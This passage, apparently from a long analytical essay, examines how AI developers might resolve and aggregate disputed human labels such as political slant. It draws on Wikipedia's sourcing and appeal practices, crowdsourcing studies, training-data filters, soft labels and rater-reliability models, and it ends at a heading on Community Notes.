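Individual workers' accuracy rose from 58% to 78% with this method. For the same money, the full procedure got 84% of the answers right, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable.

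In an early version, which failed, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Drapeau and colleagues responded by keeping only workers whose explanations scored well on a formula for the complexity of prose. That filter may be harmless when the question is where someone lived, but on a political question it could skew a carefully balanced panel, because people who write complex sentences may differ politically from people who don't.

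Chen, Bragg and colleagues (*Cicero*, 2018) trained workers on the same task, admitted only those who got every screening question right, and had pairs with opposite answers argue live in a chat window. A comparison group used the earlier method of reading one written counterargument.

| | One written counterargument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 38 |
| Gain in average accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
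| Average time per exchange | 13.6 seconds | 225.3 seconds |
| Pay per worker per exchange | $0.05 | $0.50 |

Live discussion improved accuracy more than twice as much but took almost 17 times as long, largely because workers had to wait for each other's replies. In a second experiment, 12 workers solved word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers, and their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. That experiment had no comparison group, and workers earned a bonus for finishing with the right answer.

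The cost is manageable if a developer reserves discussion for items that raters disagree on. Suppose 5% of 100,000 items are disputed. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, one two-person discussion per disputed item would cost $5,000, while discussing every item would cost $100,000.

### Persuasion or giving in

Two people can also end up agreeing because one of them is tired of arguing. The accuracy figures offer a way to check. When two workers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 50%. Let *q* be the chance that they settle on the right answer. If they always end up agreeing, the discussion changes their average accuracy by

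*q* − 0.5.

If one of the two gives in at random, *q* is 0.5 and accuracy does not improve. Chen and colleagues measured an improvement, so right answers must have won more often than wrong ones.

They also read the transcripts to see why workers changed their answers. In the task about where people lived, they attributed 79% of changes to a convincing argument, 18% to learning a rule and 3% to agreeing on what the question meant. In the word puzzles, they attributed 55% to convincing arguments. But they had no category for workers who gave up, and those workers may well have typed something like "good point" and been counted as persuaded.

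Right answers can also win because people who know the rule tend to sound sure of themselves, and their partners may defer to their confidence rather than their arguments. Confidence is often a useful sign of who is right on a factual question, but on a political question it may show only who cares more. Political questions also have no answer key from which to calculate *q*.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed the experiment in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* to give workers less reason to give in. Workers did the task about where people lived and a more subjective one, deciding whether a text was sarcastic. They first labelled texts alone, then joined groups of three, each with one dissenter, under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot". The groups discussed each case in two rounds an hour apart.

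After the second round, each worker chose a final label, and "irresolvable" was one of the options. Nobody saw the others' final choices until everyone had decided. Workers who had few disagreements got other tasks to fill the time, so nobody could save work by guessing what the others would say.

Schaekermann and colleagues also found that discussion could raise accuracy. Whether a group resolved a case depended on how far its members disagreed at the start and why, how much and how well they discussed it, and the kind of task. The researchers also cite older studies in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more and felt more confident afterwards. A developer that insists on agreement could therefore get labels that look more certain than the raters' first opinions justify.

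The ten raters who split over the voter identification answer might discover they had been using "slanted" to mean different things, and the developer could then fix the guidelines. Or one rater might know of research on impersonation that the others hadn't seen. If they still disagree once they share a definition and the facts, "irresolvable" describes the item better than a majority verdict.

### Wikibench: a personal label and a shared one

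Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Wikibench, a labelling system that works much like a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia's volunteers use machine-learning models to find vandalism, and those models need labelled edits for training and testing. An earlier website, Wikilabels, had one volunteer judge each edit alone. Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians, who wanted to discuss labels in public and to label edits as part of their normal work.

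In Wikibench, a volunteer who is already checking an edit can label it on the same screen. The volunteer says whether the edit damages the article and whether its author meant well, and can mark the judgement as low-confidence or add a note. This judgement is the *individual label*, and only the volunteer who gave it can change it.

Each edit also has a *primary label*, which is supposed to represent consensus. It starts as a copy of the first individual label. Anyone may change it, as with the text of an article, and Wikibench then notifies people who labelled the edit earlier. Wikibench never sets the primary label by majority vote.

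Wikibench finds edits that need discussion by turning their labels into numbers and calculating the standard deviation. "Damaging" counts as 1 and "not damaging" as −1, or 0.5 and −0.5 if the person was unsure. Two confident votes for "damaging" and one confident vote against give 0.94. If the dissenter was unsure, the figure drops to 0.71. Kuo and colleagues also looked at confidence separately, and took a split among unsure people as a sign that the edit is ambiguous and a split among confident people as a sign of a real difference of opinion.

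Twelve Wikipedians used the system for a week and labelled 757 edits. During the week when all twelve were active, at least two people labelled 79% of newly added edits. The share was 57% when including edits added later, as people dropped out.

Discussion also changed the rules. One edit added links to a passage already full of them. Some participants called this damaging because it made the passage harder to read, and others disagreed. The participants realised that nobody had defined "damaging" precisely, and they wrote a new definition under which an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is not damaging. In another case, a participant couldn't see what was wrong with a picture of a coffee product until an editor from Singapore pointed out that the company logo made it a copyright violation.

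Kuo and colleagues then tested the labels. They had asked participants to use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels, and the two sets of labels differed on 33 edits. Five other Wikipedians labelled those 33 without seeing the earlier labels and reached a consensus on an ordinary talk page. Their answers tended to match Wikibench's primary labels.

This check doesn't show that discussion improved the labels, because many Wikibench labels reflected several people's opinions, while each Wikilabels label reflected only one. A vote among three people who never discussed the edit might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test that. The check also left out the 57 edits on which the two sources agreed, though both could have been wrong.

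The study doesn't show whether volunteers would keep this up either, because it lasted one week and Kuo and colleagues offered each of the twelve participants $150 and asked for at least three discussions a day. Participants could also see who had given each label, and one worried that if the "big guys" labelled an edit one way, "maybe the small guys will follow". Most importantly for slant, the researchers did not recruit participants by political view, and vandalism rarely divides people by party, so the study shows that people can label this way but not that political opponents would.

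### Why reverts are a poor substitute for labels

A developer could instead use records of what people have already done. Wikipedia logs every revert, so millions of edits are already marked as ones that somebody disliked. The Wikimedia Foundation used these logs to train Revert-Risk, a vandalism detector meant to replace ORES, which had learned from labels that volunteers gave deliberately. Revert-Risk beat ORES in almost every comparison when the task was to predict reverts.

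The ranking reversed on Wikibench's labels, with ORES scoring 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. Kuo and colleagues used AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With 757 edits, the gap between the two detectors has a margin of error of about 0.04 by a standard approximation, so it is probably not due to chance. But the participants warned that their edits were not a representative sample, and a different mix might give a different gap.

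Each model did better on the test that resembled its own training, so reverts and considered labels measure different things. Editors revert for many reasons besides damage. In one case, an editor kept removing vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back. The log recorded the good edit as reverted, and Revert-Risk flagged it as damaging. A bad edit may also go unreverted because nobody watches the page.

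This could introduce slant on political articles. If supporters of identification laws watch the article more closely than opponents do, they will revert more of the edits they dislike. A model trained on those reverts would learn to treat the opponents' edits as damage. AI developers face the same problem if they use complaints or thumbs-down clicks as labels, because those also depend on who bothers to submit them.

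### When the author of a label is disqualified

In January 2025, the Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the subject of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct. It did not decide what should happen to the text they had already written.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, thinks text written by banned editors needs checking. In October 2026, its advocacy report *Damage Done* accused Wikipedia of leaving biased edits in place and failing to review banned editors' work. The ADL had already accused Wikipedia of bias a year earlier, in *Editing for Hate*. A consistent rule would require checking text from both sides, since the eight banned editors included people from each.

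Wikipedia's policies suggest that a banned editor's text should still be judged by its sources, because the ban is a judgement on the editor's behaviour. Any other editor can challenge a doubtful sentence. Automatically deleting a banned editor's work would remove accurate material and give people a reason to get their opponents banned.

This reply works only if opponents are still around to object. A sentence that survives for years while they are watching has been tested, but it may survive just as long if they have left. Steinsson's account of departing editors suggests that this can happen.

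A developer should consider why a rater was disqualified before deciding whether to keep their labels. If the rater clicked at random or invented reasons, all their labels are suspect. If the rater was rude to a reviewer, the labels may be fine. If the rater lost the job for disagreeing too often, discarding the labels would also remove that dissent from the data.

When the reason is unclear, the developer can take a sample. Suppose a dismissed rater labelled 2,000 items. Reviewers check 200 of those labels, mixed with 200 from raters in good standing, without knowing which are which. If they overturn 30% of the dismissed rater's labels and 10% of the others, the gap is too large to be chance, and the remaining 1,800 need checking. If they overturn about 10% of both, the labels can stay.

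A developer that stores each rater's vote can remove a bad rater's influence more easily than Wikipedia can remove a banned editor's, because later editors build on the banned editor's sentences until nobody can easily separate them. If two of the six raters who called the voter identification answer slanted turn out to have clicked at random, removing their votes leaves a tie at four to four. A developer that kept only the label "slanted" couldn't discover the tie.

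### The least a contestable label needs

A rater who wants to challenge a label has to know why it was given. When raters split, the developer should at least collect one sentence of reasons from each side and the guideline that side relied on. Raters who disagree should see each other's reasons under made-up names, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. They should then give their final answers privately.

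The label also needs a history that includes the reason for every later change, as well as the dated votes and guideline versions that help to explain rising agreement. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change was a correction or a reversal under pressure.

Any rater who worked on the item should be able to appeal. Appeals do change decisions on Wikipedia. Zhang found a list of 80 closed requests for comment that editors had later reviewed, and 25% of the decisions were changed while 40% stood. Two editors kept most of the list by hand, and it covers only about 1% of all requests, so it isn't good evidence of how often closers are wrong in general. Many requests on Wikipedia lingered, so an appeal also needs a deadline and a default outcome. For instance, if nobody has decided after 30 days, the developer could mark the item as unresolved and keep it out of training.

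The reviewer who decides an appeal should not have voted on the item or supervised anyone who did, and should explain the decision in writing. The developer should assign the cases, because reviewers who can choose will tend to avoid heated ones. It should also protect reviewers from losing work over an unpopular decision. The developer would still pay them, so they would not be independent of the company even though they had no part in the dispute.

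Finally, a successful appeal has to change the test or model that uses the label. If the label belongs to a test, the developer can correct it and recalculate every model's score. If a model has already learned from the label, the developer can't retrain the model for each correction, and needs a rule, set in advance, for when the accumulated corrections justify retraining.

The direction of the corrections should matter as well as their number. Suppose appeals overturn 30 of 1,000 labels on election law. If 15 change from "slanted" to "not slanted" and 15 change the other way, the errors may roughly cancel out. If 28 change in the same direction, the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance is less than one in a million. The model may have learned a lean, or one side may have appealed more often. Checking a random sample of labels that nobody appealed would show which, and if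 the same lean appears there, the developer should retrain the model.

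## Can sourcing rules settle disputes over data and labels?

A reviewer who hears an appeal against a label needs some basis for deciding it. Wikipedia's editors usually look to published sources, which settles many factual disputes because people who disagree about the world can often agree about what a newspaper printed. Relying on sources also starts arguments over which publications to trust, and those can be as political as the original dispute. An AI developer can also use published sources to check whether a claim in an answer is true, but not to establish whether the answer is rude.

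### From truth to sources

The two editors who argued about undetected voter impersonation may never agree on how common it is. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, the article depends on what reliable sources report, so the editors don't have to agree with each other or with the sources. If reliable sources report that proven cases are rare, the article can say so. If good sources also report the argument about undetected cases, the article can attribute that argument to the people who make it.

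The narrower question is easier because both editors can read the same pages. But an article will repeat any error that the good sources share until one of them corrects it.

An editor who dislikes the result can look for better sources or argue that the existing ones are unreliable. The second option is tempting for anyone with a political aim, because a decision about one large news outlet can affect thousands of articles.

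### How editors grade an outlet

Editors argue about outlets on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum with searchable archives. The same names kept coming up, so in 2018 editors began a list of past verdicts, known as the perennial sources list. It has five main grades:

| Grade | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts | CNN, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Nation* |
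| Marginally reliable | They have no consensus, or must judge case by case | *National Review*, Salon, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it about a living person | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may cite it for little except uncontroversial statements about itself | *Daily Mail*, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | Wikipedia's software blocks links to it | Breitbart News, Natural News |

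The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, became Wikipedia's first deprecated source in February 2017. Supporters of the decision cited the paper's poor fact-checking and fabrication. Opponents replied that it was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* suspected in an editorial that Wikipedia's editors cared less about accuracy than about the *Mail*'s opinions.

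Wikipedia's editors can grade a source differently on different subjects. In 2010, they decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for science and politics, citing its coverage of the pandemic and climate change, and by June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on science and politics. In 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, they rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but reliable on extremism in the United States. Both ADL reports accusing Wikipedia of bias came after that decision.

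Editors are supposed to grade sources on accuracy rather than politics. In a 2023 discussion of Al Jazeera in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 421*, an editor cited the guideline that reliable sources need not be neutral, unbiased or objective. Another argued that if Al Jazeera had serious problems, other international outlets would have reported them. This test is sensible but circular, because it uses outlets that editors already trust to judge others. It will therefore miss any fault that all the outlets share.

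The grades change what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova et al., 2023) found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source. This shows that editors enforce the list, but not how many of the removed citations supported false claims.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, includes only outlets that people have argued about. According to the list, an outlet's absence means only that nobody has seriously questioned its reliability yet. A developer who kept only text from the top-rated outlets would therefore discard many sound local newspapers and specialist journals. Editors may reopen a rating when circumstances change, new evidence appears or someone has a new argument.

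### The dispute over CBS News

In the fall of 2025, David Ellison, the new controlling owner of Paramount, the parent company of the American broadcaster CBS News, hired Bari Weiss to reshape the news division. Michigan Public (2026) describes Weiss as a former conservative opinion writer and editor. Liberal critics said Weiss was serving owners who are allies of President Trump and wanted his approval for a takeover. Weiss denied this. Some CBS journalists welcomed the appointment, and others objected to Weiss's editorial choices.

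The Wikipedia Flood's *Wikipedia Editors Debate* (2026) describes what followed on the noticeboard. The blog campaigns against what it considers Wikipedia's anti-Israel bias, so its commentary is hostile, but it quotes and links to the discussions. Tony Dokoupil, CBS's new evening anchor, had told viewers that the press put "too much weight in the analysis of academics or elites". In the thread "Adding to the CBS watch pile", Masem, a longtime administrator, took this as a possible sign that CBS would disregard experts. Masem added that editors could take no action yet and should wait to see the reporting.

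In late June 2026 another editor opened a request for comment on the "Reliability of CBS News under Bari Weiss". The discussion was still inconclusive on August 6, past the usual 30 days.

Masem's caution fits the guideline better than the request's title does, because naming Weiss there encourages people to vote on her instead of on CBS's accuracy. The guideline does not require sources to be neutral, so neither a move to the right nor an anchor's opinion of academics is a reason to downgrade CBS. Editors would need evidence that CBS now publishes more false statements or corrects fewer of them.

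That evidence is hard to collect. Suppose 1% of an outlet's stories contained a serious error under its old management and 2% do under the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, editors would have to check about 2,300 stories from each period. In practice, people bring a handful of bad examples to the noticeboard, which they could do for any large outlet.

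If editors did find a decline at CBS, they could lower its rating from that date and leave the rating of older reports unchanged. They have done this with the technology site CNET, which they rate as generally reliable before a change of owner in October 2020, disputed for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

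The Wikipedia Flood claims there is a double standard and that Al Jazeera receives no such scrutiny, but Al Jazeera did receive some in the 2023 discussion. A fair test of this claim would compare how many errors it took to start each discussion and to change each rating.

### The lean of the news that Wikipedia cites

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, measured the political lean of cited outlets across the whole English edition. They started from 29.3 million citations in over six million articles, as the articles stood in May 2020. They looked up the 140,000 most-cited web domains in the Media Bias Monitor, which scores an outlet by the politics of its Facebook followers. The score is

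−2 × (very liberal) − 1 × (liberal) + 1 × (conservative) + 2 × (very conservative),

where each bracket is that group's share of the followers and moderates count as zero. For example, an outlet whose followers are 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative scores −0.5.

That is almost exactly the average they found, which was −0.51 across the 4.9 million citations they could score. Most citations scored between −1 and 0. The lean appeared in all the broad subject areas, including science and geography, and was slightly stronger in articles on politics.

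To see whether reliability could explain it, Yang and Colavizza added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on factual accuracy. They ran a regression on 604,459 citations, with adjustments for the article's subject. Adding each grade's coefficient to the baseline gives these estimates:

| Factual rating of the outlet | Estimated lean |
|---|---|
| Very high | −0.40 |
| High | −0.65 |
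| Mostly factual | −0.56 |
| Mixed | −0.76 |
| Low | −0.47 |
| Very low | −0.49 |

The lean remains at every level of reliability and doesn't rise or fall steadily across levels. Reliability and subject together account for less than 5% of the variation.

The reliability ratings are open to doubt. Media Bias/Fact Check may rate an outlet after reviewing only five stories. If one in ten of an outlet's stories contains an error, a sample of five will include no errors 59% of the time. The site rated *The Guardian* as mixed, whereas Wikipedia's editors consider it generally reliable. *The Guardian* supplies more than half of all citations to the most liberal group of outlets, so this disagreement probably explains much of the −0.76 in the table.

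The lean scores describe the outlets' audiences. Dolan (2025) points out in *Wikipedia's news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* that a liberal-leaning outlet can publish a perfectly neutral article. Nearly half of the citations are in articles about culture, where an editor may be using *The Guardian* for the date of a concert. Yang and Colavizza did not examine what editors took from each source.

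### Imported slant or uneven reliability

Critics think the sourcing rules pass the bias of the press on to Wikipedia. If editors must follow reliable sources, and the outlets they call reliable lean left, even neutral editing will produce articles that lean left. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an opinion piece, says that *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Weekly Standard* were the only American conservative outlets with the top rating. It also says that, of two New York tabloids, editors rate the left-leaning *Daily News* as reliable and the right-leaning *Post* as unreliable. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that Larry Sanger campaigned against the noticeboard's decisions to deprecate sources for two years before his ban.

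Other language editions show that the sourcing rule leads articles to reproduce whatever the local press contains. The Persian Wikipedia, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English edition largely rejects.

Defenders reply that accuracy need not be spread evenly between left and right. If more of the large conservative outlets publish false stories, a fair grader will reject more of them. The list also has poor grades for two left-wing outlets, Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats.

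Yang and Colavizza's regression controls for reliability, but its results fit both readings. Suppose there are 100 highly reliable outlets of equal size, and 80 of them lean left. An editor with no political preference who picks among them at random will cite a left-leaning one 80% of the time. The regression would show a left lean among highly reliable sources, just as it would if the editor were biased. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare the outlets editors cite with all the outlets of similar accuracy they could have cited.

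Grades from people of both parties would also help. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,980 Americans in two experiments how much they trusted 60 news sites. Some were mainstream, some highly partisan, and some published invented stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream sites less than Democrats did, but people in both parties trusted them far more than the other two kinds. When the researchers weighted the parties equally, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

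This supports the defenders on extreme cases, since the low grades for the worst sites aren't just a liberal opinion. It helps much less with CBS News. A correlation across 60 sites that range from national newspapers to hoaxes will be high even if the raters can't rank the newspapers correctly, and the most bitter noticeboard disputes are about large, established outlets. Ratings also became much less accurate when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who didn't know a site. Unfamiliarity was a useful sign that a site was unreliable, but it would count against a careful small newspaper.

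### Quality filters as source grades

AI developers grade sources whenever they filter training text, usually with a program that scores each web page. Brown and colleagues (2020) described such a filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from a set of text they considered good, which included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Each page got a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether to keep it. The formula they used works out to

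P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9.

A page with a score of 1 always stays. A page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of staying, which falls to less than 3% at 0.5 and about one in 500 at 0. Small differences in how closely a page resembles the preferred text therefore greatly affect its chance of entering the training data.

Brown and colleagues also weighted their sources. Wikipedia was about 0.6% of the text they had collected but 3% of the text used in training. They trained the model on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average, but used less than half of the filtered web text.

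Meta's filter for its first LLaMA model depended more directly on Wikipedia's sourcing. Touvron and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded web pages that didn't resemble them. The lean that Yang and Colavizza found could reach a model this way. If editors stop citing a newspaper, the classifier's positive examples will include fewer pages like that newspaper's. The effect may be weak, because the classifier scores pages on their wording, not their publisher.

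A filter that judges text by its wording has a different problem, because it measures only resemblance to reference texts, whereas an editor who grades an outlet at least tries to find out whether its stories are true. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. On news articles, its scores did not track factual reliability. Rural areas of the United States vote more Republican than cities, so a filter like this could remove more text from conservative places even without a rule about politics.

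*AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) examined the same question by applying ten filters to 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves, then comparing whose sites were kept. Some quality filters in effect selected for subject matter, and some filters meant to select English text missed English pages from certain parts of the world. *Organize the Web* (Wettig and colleagues, 2025) also found that selecting pages for quality changes the mix of topics.

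In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron and colleagues (2025) drew large samples from the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish all their data, and used a program to label each document's political orientation. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the dominant position in the data correlated strongly with the model's positions on policy. The study doesn't establish how much of the imbalance came from filtering and how much was already on the web.

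A developer could check whether a filter favours one political side by labelling a sample of pages before and after filtering. Suppose the sample starts with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning pages, and the filter keeps 40% of the left-leaning pages and 30% of the right-leaning ones. Of the remaining pages, 57% will be left-leaning. As with Wikipedia's citations, that gap might reflect bias or a real difference in quality, so the developer should repeat the comparison among pages that fact-checkers consider equally accurate. If the gap persists among those pages, accuracy doesn't explain it.

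Developers could also follow Wikipedia in having filters score pages separately by subject, as its editors do with Fox News. They could allow appeals too. On Wikipedia, an outlet's defenders can read the discussion that led to its grade and request a new discussion, but a publisher usually has no way of learning that a filter has removed its pages.

### Labels with evidence attached

Annotators can follow a version of the verifiability rule if the developer asks them to support each label with a source. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) did this for *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 short claims. Annotators decided whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or contained too little information to tell. For the first two labels, they also had to mark the sentences that justified their choice. A true claim could therefore be labelled as having too little information if Wikipedia didn't contain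 the evidence for it.

Agreement on the three labels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68, which can be read on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. That is well above the agreement Ali and colleagues found on toxicity among people with the same politics. People seem to agree more when they can point to a sentence, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

Recorded evidence also helps reveal when a correct label was chosen without the right evidence. The best program that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 51% of claims correctly, but only 32% when it also had to find the correct evidence.

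Evidence can bring opposing raters closer together on political material. *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments and reduces partisan bias* (Resnick and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which liberals and conservatives judged whether 374 online articles were misleading. One group just read each article. A second group also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and a third reviewed links that the second had collected. Liberals and conservatives disagreed less in both groups that used evidence. The raters who searched for evidence themselves came closest to journalists' verdicts, and a panel of 16 of them predicted another journalist's rating better than three journalists did.

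Raters don't always need to search for evidence. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans only the headline and opening sentence of 207 news articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. A developer could start with quick ratings and pay for research only on items where raters disagree.

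Both studies treat professional judgement as the right answer, so they can't detect a slant that journalists and fact-checkers share. The noticeboard has the same weakness. A developer can't eliminate it but can reduce it by asking for primary evidence where it exists. For the claim that voter impersonation is rare, court records and election audits are better evidence than a newspaper's summary of them, and raters who distrust the newspaper may accept the originals.

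### What a source cannot settle

Sources can settle part of the dispute over whether the voter identification answer is slanted. A rater who thinks impersonation is common can be asked for evidence, and if nobody finds any, the sentence stands. Sources can also help decide whether the opponents' case deserves three times the space, if the raters accept due weight as the standard and agree on which publications to count.

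No source could refute a rater who thinks fairness means giving each side equal space, or one who finds an answer condescending. A psychologist could report how many readers feel insulted by a sentence, but the developer would still have to decide how many is too many.

A written standard can take the place of the source in such cases. If the guidelines call an answer rude when it mocks the user or comments on their intelligence, a rater can quote the offending words and the clause they break. Another rater can check both, though people will still disagree about borderline cases.

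Developers already use standards of this kind to choose training text. For FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a language model score about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using written criteria. They trained a smaller classifier on those scores and kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about nine-tenths of the text. Anyone can read the criteria and argue that they are wrong, even though nobody can look up a page's educational value.

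A standard, however, has a different kind of authority from a source. A court record is evidence of what happened for any reader, but a guideline clause records what the developer decided, so quoting it proves only that a label is consistent with that decision. The developer should therefore store the two kinds of support separately, so that appeals can go to the right person. Someone who knows the evidence can handle a complaint that a study was wrong, but a complaint that the definition of "rude" is unfair to blunt people has to go to someone who can change the definition.

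## How should divided judgements be combined into one label?

Raters may still disagree after checking the evidence and hearing each other's reasons, so a developer needs a rule for turning their votes into a label. The label can depend on which rule the developer chooses. For the same ten votes on the voter identification answer, a majority vote gives "slanted", a widely used statistical model gives "not slanted", and the method that the social network X uses to select crowd-written notes gives no label.

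Suppose the developer recruits without quotas and gets four raters who support voter identification laws and six who oppose them. They vote like this:

| | Slanted | Not slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Four supporters of the laws | 4 | 0 |
| Six opponents of the laws | 2 | 4 |

### Majority votes and soft labels

A majority vote labels the answer "slanted" by six to four. Majority voting is fast, and anyone can check the count. It also works well on easy items. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), a study of sexism labels, found that majority labels captured raters' opinions well when the sexism was clear. But when the vote is close, as it is here, the label doesn't show that four people disagreed.

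Using the majority label can make a test of AI models misleading. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined labels for sexism in Arabic comments. On comments where the annotators had split two to one, the models disagreed with the majority label 30–45% of the time. An annotator picked at random would disagree with it a third of the time, so much of the models' apparent error matched real disagreement among people. In 19 of the comments the study looked at closely, the writer made derogatory generalisations about women but the majority label was "not sexist". One annotator had called 14 of those 19 sexist, and a model that agreed with that annotator was marked wrong.

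A developer can avoid this by keeping the whole distribution of votes as a *soft label*, here 60% "slanted" and 40% "not slanted". A classifier trained on it predicts a probability *p* that the answer is slanted and pays a penalty of

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

With the soft label, the penalty is smallest when *p* is 0.6. With the majority label, the penalty is −ln *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so the classifier learns to be more certain than the raters were. Similarly, in a reward model, if ten raters prefer answer A to answer B by six to four, the soft label pulls the gap between the two scores towards ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, while the majority label keeps widening it.

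With a soft label, the developer still has to decide whether the answer is good enough to use. The label "60% slanted" could also result from a dispute between two camps, ten people who all found the case difficult, or a panel with several careless members. To tell these apart, the developer needs the individual votes and each rater's position on the issue.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against combining preferences at all, partly because a few thousand annotators shape models that billions of people use. That may be a good argument about tone or length, but applied to slant, it could mean giving supporters and opponents of identification laws different answers to suit their tastes, instead of one that both could accept as fair.

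### Models of rater reliability

Some raters are careless or misunderstand the task, so it seems sensible to give their votes less weight. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, published by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene in 1979, which estimates each rater's error rate without knowing any of the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of labelled videos, used it in four steps:

1. Estimate the right label for each item from the raters' votes.
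2. Count how often each rater disagrees with those estimates.
3. Estimate the labels again, with more weight for raters who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps up to a stopping point set in advance.

The simplest version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy, *a*. A vote for a label multiplies that label's odds by *a*/(1 − *a*).

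Suppose the ten raters have also labelled 100 other answers about elections. The six opponents of identification laws tend to vote alike and usually outvote the four supporters, so the model's first estimates of the right labels are mostly the opponents' labels. Compared with those estimates, each opponent is right 90% of the time and each supporter 60%. An opponent's vote therefore multiplies the odds by 9, and a supporter's by 1.5. Starting from even odds, the odds that the voter identification answer is slanted are

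1.5⁴ × 9² / 9⁴ = 0.0625,

which is a probability of about 6%. The model overrules the majority and labels the answer "not slanted" with 94% confidence.

The supporters may have a different idea of fairness rather than have made mistakes. The model cannot represent that, because it treats every item as having one right label and any other vote as an error. If the panel had had six supporters and four opponents, the same procedure could have marked the opponents as unreliable.

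It is safer to measure reliability on items with undisputed answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that the Dawid-Skene model approximates this method when nobody knows the right answers. If all ten raters are 90% accurate, their votes count equally, and a vote of six to four gives odds of 9⁶/9⁴ = 81, or a probability of 99%. This removes the penalty on supporters, but it is far too confident for such a close vote. The calculation assumes that four people who are each wrong one time in ten all happened to be wrong about this item. It is much more likely that the raters understand "slanted" differently.

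Another problem is that slant is a matter of degree, whereas the Dawid-Skene model sorts items into a few distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine ratings from AI judges, points out that the model is therefore misspecified when quality varies continuously. Weighting raters by reliability can still be worthwhile on questions with a right answer, as it was in Drapeau and colleagues' task about where people had lived.

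### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers say openly whose views should count. The developer decides how many jury seats go to raters with particular characteristics. A model trained on individual raters' past labels predicts how each rater would judge a new item. The program draws jurors at random to fill the seats, averages their predicted judgements, repeats this many times, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

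In the voter identification example, the model might predict that every supporter would say "slanted" and a third of opponents would. A jury of six supporters and six opponents would then find the answer slanted by eight votes to four. A jury of three supporters and nine opponents would split six to six. The developer chooses the mix deliberately, as with a recruitment quota, and has to write it down, so critics can challenge it.

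The verdict is harder to question because it comes from predicted votes by people who never saw the item and can't explain their reasons. The predictions are also rough. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual raters' judgements of offensive text with an average error of 0.87 points from the text alone, 0.88 with the rater's identity added, and 0.77 with demographic information too. Raters had labelled only about 20 examples each, which may be why adding their identity did not help. A program that relies on demographics will tend to make wrong predictions for anyone who is unusual for their group, such as a conservative who opposes identification laws.

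### How Community Notes combines ratings

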